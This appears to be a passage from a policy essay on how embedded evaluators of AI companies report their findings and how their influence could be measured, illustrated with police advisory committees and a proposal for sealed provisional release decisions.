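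Publishing an evaluation's limits helps careful readers, but most people will see only a headline. "Outside experts agree that the risk was low" accurately summarizes half of METR's November review but leaves out the early warning threshold. The Ombudsman's report on Robodebt gave ministers a similar defence against criticism. Transluce accepts that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of transparency and accountability. It would help if companies had to print an evaluator's main reservation wherever they quoted its conclusion.

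Delaying publication can add to the false comfort. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, and software companies have worked this way for decades. But during a long delay, people keep relying on a system that evaluators know has a problem. A fixed deadline would limit this, with an extension only if the company could explain why it needed one.

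### Measuring influence

The share of a body's advice that the organisation follows can overstate its influence, because a body can raise that share by giving timid advice. Suppose a police committee makes 40 recommendations in a year and the force follows 30, or 75%. If the force had already planned 24 of those changes, the committee caused only six. Suppose another committee makes ten recommendations and the force follows four, or 40%. If the force had planned none of the four, and one of them stopped a tool that would have sent officers to the wrong homes, the second committee probably did more good.

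A better measure would have the force lodge a written plan for each project with the commissioner before the committee gives its advice. Anyone could then compare the plan with what the force did after the advice. A year later, somebody should check whether the change was still in place and whether errors had fallen. The method would miss projects that analysts improved or dropped because they expected awkward questions, as some German project teams do before their compliance units see a proposal. Interviews could catch some of these, although analysts may be reluctant to admit that they had considered something worse.

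Embedded evaluation would be easy to measure in this way, because AI companies already write plans and safety arguments before they train or release a model. An evaluator could receive the company's provisional decision sealed, carry out the assessment and then publish whether the final decision differed. If 20 assessments led to no changes, the company might be very good at safety, or it might have stopped listening to the evaluators. The evaluators' list of unresolved disagreements would help to show which.
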